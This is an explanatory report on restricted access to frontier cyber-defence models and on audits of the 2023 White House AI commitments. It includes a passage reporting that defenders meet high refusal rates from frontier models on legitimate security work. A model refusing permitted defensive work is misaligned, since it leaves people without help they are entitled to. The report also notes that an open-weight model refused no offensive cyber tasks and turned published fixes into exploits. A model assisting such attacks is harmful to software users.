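Individuals and organisations can apply for both tiers. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password useless on its own. Identity checks cannot address the model's own behaviour. For that, OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and encourages them to use a review system that can block risky actions.

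In early November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders in Daybreak Red. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the model's users. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on a test of simulated attacks and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%. Each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks, so they do not show which model is better.

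### The case for a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both want defenders to find flaws before attackers do. Attackers cannot use a flaw that everyone has already repaired, so defenders should have the new models first. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers could release them without safeguards.

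Starting with the most widely used software makes sense because one repair there can protect many people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. But it had only about 200 partners at the time, and it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools.

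The argument holds only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get similar models, and if early access does not leave those without it much worse off. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Todd writes that Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

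### Objections to restricted access

O'Shei objects that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects they rely on have no such budget. This objection applies less to the current rules than to those in place in April. Individual maintainers can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid Claude plan, and OpenAI accepts individuals in both of its tiers. OpenAI also helped to found Patch the Planet, which pays researchers to help maintainers fix flaws. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, had joined by June, according to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026). For many small projects, though, the bigger shortage is time to make repairs.

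Vetting also establishes who applicants are more reliably than what they intend. According to an account published by AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher blocked by Claude's safeguards one morning was approved that afternoon. An honest employee can later turn dishonest, and a thief can steal an approved account. But an identity check makes it harder to pose as a security company, as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did, and it gives investigators a name afterwards. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge partners on both their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. Applicants now describe their work when they apply, but Anthropic still has to take part of their answer on trust.

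A related complaint is that private companies now decide whom to protect. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and its terms exclude Chinese firms. Governments also have some influence, though in practice this has mostly been the US government. After Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to them, and the company later restored it. A public body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, but it might be slower, and a few weeks matter when the head start lasts only months.

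The developers also have a commercial interest. Restricting access reduces their sales in the short term, but it advertises how powerful their models are and ties security teams to their products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that is putting the company's cyber models into other companies' security products. This gives smaller organisations access to models they could not run alone, and it brings OpenAI more revenue. Security and commercial motives often favour the same decision, so sales alone do not show which one is driving it.

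Refusals are the most immediate problem for people doing legitimate work. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models. A two-day review is quick for a planned project but too slow for a hospital under attack. Security teams therefore need to apply before an emergency, and small organisations with nobody assigned to security are the least likely to do so.

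### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit the head start, because anyone can download them, run them privately and remove any safeguards. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

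Some of these models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight progress had overtaken the debate about restricting Mythos. The argument is partly right, because restricted access can delay attackers' use of a capability but not prevent it. But it goes too far if open-weight models are still six months behind, since a good deal of software can be repaired in that time.

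The first partners received Mythos Preview in April. If the same lag applies, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived in October or early November. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual maintainers on 6 October, so they would have had almost no head start on the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. They did get a head start on the flaws that only the newer Mythos 5.1 could find.

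A lag of six and a half months is about 200 days. If a partner needs 30 days to find a flaw, the maintainers take the customary 90 days to release a patch, and users take another 60 days to install it, the whole process takes 180 days, which leaves 20 to spare. With a lag of four months, or about 120 days, attackers would get an equivalent model on the day the patch came out.

Actual repair times vary widely. PHP's developers took 71 days after seeing a working attack, Palo Alto Networks took about six months to fix Fragnesia, and most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November. The head start is probably long enough to be valuable for well-staffed companies that update their users' software automatically, but probably not for much open-source software or for devices that their owners rarely update.

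A published fix can end the head start much sooner. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update containing them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers' open-weight model does not have to match the best closed model at finding flaws if they can read the fixes that the closed model helped to produce. The most important delay is then the one between publishing a fix and installing it. Browser makers can shorten this to days, but owners of old routers may leave fixes uninstalled for years.

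## Audits of the 2023 promise

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Nine companies earned the point for supporting work on society's greatest challenges, but only one earned it for work on cancer and none for work on cyber threats.

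### How the scoring worked

Each indicator is based on a phrase in the commitments. For the indicator on greatest challenges, the researchers turned the promise to "support research and development" into criteria for awarding the point. A company had to do more than provide money, for example by deploying its main model, collaborating closely or sharing resources. The work had to aim at public benefit rather than profit, and the problem had to be fundamental and widely recognised. These criteria are stricter than the promise, which a company could keep just by funding a laboratory.

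The researchers collected reports, blog posts, policies and technical documents from each company. They then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more, and checked the results themselves. They excluded news reports and leaks.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117. Two people who each awarded 53% of the points at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven documentation.

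### The scores

Anthropic came second with 80%, followed by Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Eight companies automatically received all four points for labelling AI-generated images and sound because their main models produce neither. Excluding those indicators for these eight companies lowers the overall average to about 50%. The full table also gives Palantir three automatic points for protecting model weights because it does not develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the companies with no points for this. As a result, Palantir's total is 47% in one place and 37% in another.

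OpenAI's score shows how the points add up:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Points it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangers | 3 of 3 | – |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | – |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | Detecting threats from insiders |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 of 2 | – |
| Labelling AI-made content | 4 of 4 | – |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Limitations; appropriate uses |
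| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 (83.3%) | |

OpenAI's two points for the eighth commitment came from a project with Color Health and a free AI course for schoolteachers. The scorers gave no point for the $2 million fund it had set up with Microsoft to improve public understanding of AI, because the fund covered what AI can do but not its nature, limitations and impact. No company earned that point.

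All indicators count equally, so work on cancer, cyber threats and all other great challenges together makes up one-thirtieth of the total score. A company that did no such work could still score 97%. Anthropic came second overall without earning any of the three points for the eighth commitment.

### Evidence on society's greatest challenges

The appendices of Wang and colleagues' paper list what earned each of the nine companies the point:

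| Company | Evidence | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Projects supporting researchers | Healthcare and energy |
| IBM | $30 million of technology and services | Water management |
| Meta | Partnership with Carnegie Mellon University | Climate change |
| Microsoft | Philanthropic programme for researchers | Global health |
| Nvidia | Partnerships with other organisations | Diagnosis, healthcare and climate modelling |
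| OpenAI | Work with Color Health | Faster access to cancer treatment |
| Palantir | Partnership with an energy company | Green energy |
| Salesforce | Support for non-profit organisations | Climate change |
| Scale AI | Partnership with the think tank CSIS | International security |

The researchers describe even OpenAI's project as a way to treat cancer patients sooner rather than to find cancer earlier. Some of the health programmes may include cancer detection, but the researchers did not cite that as a reason for any of the points.

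Public benefit is hard to separate from business. Amazon received no point because it sold its services to companies working on drug development and energy use. Palantir received a point for a partnership in which an energy company used its software, although this also looks commercial. Cohere had supported a project to make AI work in more languages, but the scorers did not consider this comparable to an established problem such as cancer treatment.

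### What a point leaves out

A company earns a point for taking action, whether or not anyone benefits. OpenAI would get the same point whether its work with Color Health shortened the wait for thousands of patients or for none. A company could also keep a point while doing something that works against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

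The scores also cannot distinguish new work from work a company would have done anyway. The document that earned Meta its point on climate change dates from 2022, the year before the promise. Even a project that began in 2024 might have gone ahead without the promise.

The scorers also did not require the work to involve a frontier model. A company could earn the point by deploying its main model, collaborating closely or sharing resources, so Palantir could earn it without developing frontier models. A company could also earn it with a specialised mammogram reader, which would be useful to patients but would show little about frontier AI, the subject of the promise.

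A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. Anthropic received its zero before Project Glasswing, which might have earned it the point. Scorers could still disagree about whether it deserves the point, because Anthropic also sells access to its models.

### The researchers' defence and recommendations

Wang and colleagues accept that yes-or-no scores lose information, but argue that narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion. They published every score with its justification so that others can combine the results differently.

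They also acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly, so a company may have kept the others without publishing anything. They argue that public evidence is still a fair standard because the companies made the promises in public. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company improve its score by disclosing more. Secrecy about how model weights are protected can be justified, but they see less reason for it in research on society's greatest challenges.

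This defence works if the scores are meant to show how much the public can verify, but they do not measure how much good the promise did.

The researchers recommend three changes to future commitments:

- State a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.
- Fit each commitment to the company's role, so that a business that builds no models does not promise to protect model weights.
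- Make public verification possible, for instance through a report six months after signing that says what the company did and whether it changed its plans.

The last recommendation would help most with identifying work that a company had planned anyway. The company would still be describing its own intentions, but outsiders could compare its account with earlier announcements.

### What companies told journalists and the Brennan Center

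On the first anniversary of the commitments, before this audit, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reached a similar view. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, he said OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for such rewards, saying it had expanded the programme to include those problems.

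In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies about the White House commitments and a separate accord on AI in elections. It asked for specific actions under each numbered commitment. The replies said little about cancer or cyber threats:

- In Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025) described security testing and watermarking, but did not address the eighth commitment.
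- Google claimed to have deployed new frontier systems for health, science and the environment. The examples it then named came under the words "Beyond frontier models". They included AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, and a weather-forecasting model.
- Inflection wrote that it aimed to measure the social impact of its work and publish the results, but named no project.
- Microsoft wrote only about the elections accord.
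- Palantir replied that its business did not focus on developing frontier models, and pointed to its general mission.

One of Google's examples, AlphaMissense, analyses which genetic mutations cause disease, so it could be useful in cancer research. But Google did not mention its mammography model, and it listed its cyber-defence initiative under the commitment to protect model weights, not under the eighth commitment. A company can therefore omit relevant work from its reply or list it under another heading, and an auditor who relies on such replies may miss it.

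The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) graded only the elections accord. Twelve of the accord's 27 signatories answered the Center's request. The Center accepted their claims without checking them, but still found that many lacked detail. It blamed the absence of agreed measures and independent checks, and proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for outside audits. The White House commitments also lack agreed measures and independent checks.

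### Where the promise stands now

The promise is still formally in place, but no government body is responsible for checking it. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called for specific timelines, auditing and monitoring, but the White House added none of these. Newer pledges, such as the September 2026 accord with the Trump administration, focus on other subjects.

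Anthropic still reports on its pledges online. Wang and colleagues praised an earlier version of its web page for listing each pledge beside the company's actions, but noted that those actions did not necessarily meet their standard.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a voluntary reporting system for the G7 code. Companies that take part answer the same questionnaire, which includes a section on "advancing human and global interests", so they are easier to compare than through their separate blog posts. But companies write their own answers and can respond by listing projects, which gives the system much the same weakness as the audit. It does not require them to show that fewer people died of cancer or that fewer attacks succeeded.

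Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, which found that the largest AI companies had weakened other key voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. The grades are for safety, so they do not show that companies have cut their work on health or cyber defence.

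Companies now have commercial reasons to do such work whether or not they promised it. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) reports that a digital health adviser sees the move into life sciences as a way to find new revenue and improve public opinion of AI. These motives do not make the work less useful to patients, but they make it harder to attribute the work to the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

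### A better indicator for screening

A better indicator for cancer screening would count the cancers that screening is supposed to prevent or catch early. It could be the number of interval cancers plus advanced cancers found at the next screening, per 1,000 people screened with a company's system. The company would also report this figure for a comparable group screened without the system, and the number of false alarms in both groups.

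Unlike a count of cancers detected, this figure would not improve through overdiagnosis.

The interval cancer rate would take years to collect and would be imprecise. At the rate in the MASAI trial's control arm, a programme that screens 50,000 women would have about 88 interval cancers, and chance alone could move that number by about 18 in either direction. One programme could therefore miss a real improvement of 12%. Companies would need to pool results from several programmes and publish the uncertainty, not just the most favourable number.

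### A better indicator for cyber defence

For cyber defence, the indicator could be the time from the first report of a serious flaw until most affected computers are patched. It has to include flaws that remain open. Suppose a company reports 100 flaws on one day, and after 150 days maintainers have released patches for 12 of them, each in 14 days. The average time to release a patch for those 12 is 14 days, but the median for all 100 is more than 150 days, even without counting installation time.

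A second figure could show how long users remain exposed after a patch comes out. Multiplying the number of unpatched computers by the days they stay unpatched gives "device-days". Suppose a million computers need a patch, and half install it after 2 days and half after 60:

500,000 × 2 + 500,000 × 60 = 31 million device-days

Getting the faster half to install the fix a day sooner would save 0.5 million device-days, while getting the slower half to install it after 30 days would save 15 million. A company that wanted a better score would therefore have a reason to help the owners of neglected machines, who don't figure in a count of discovered flaws.

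Makers of software that updates automatically often know which versions their users run. For servers and routers, researchers can estimate this by scanning the internet, as they did for PHP. To judge the AI's contribution, the company would also need to compare the flaws the AI found with equally serious ones that people reported to the same maintainers without its help.

In both fields, the company should state when it planned the work and whether it used a frontier model or a specialised one. It should also name the hospitals or software projects before the results are known, as researchers do when they register a trial, so that it can't report only on the ones that did well.
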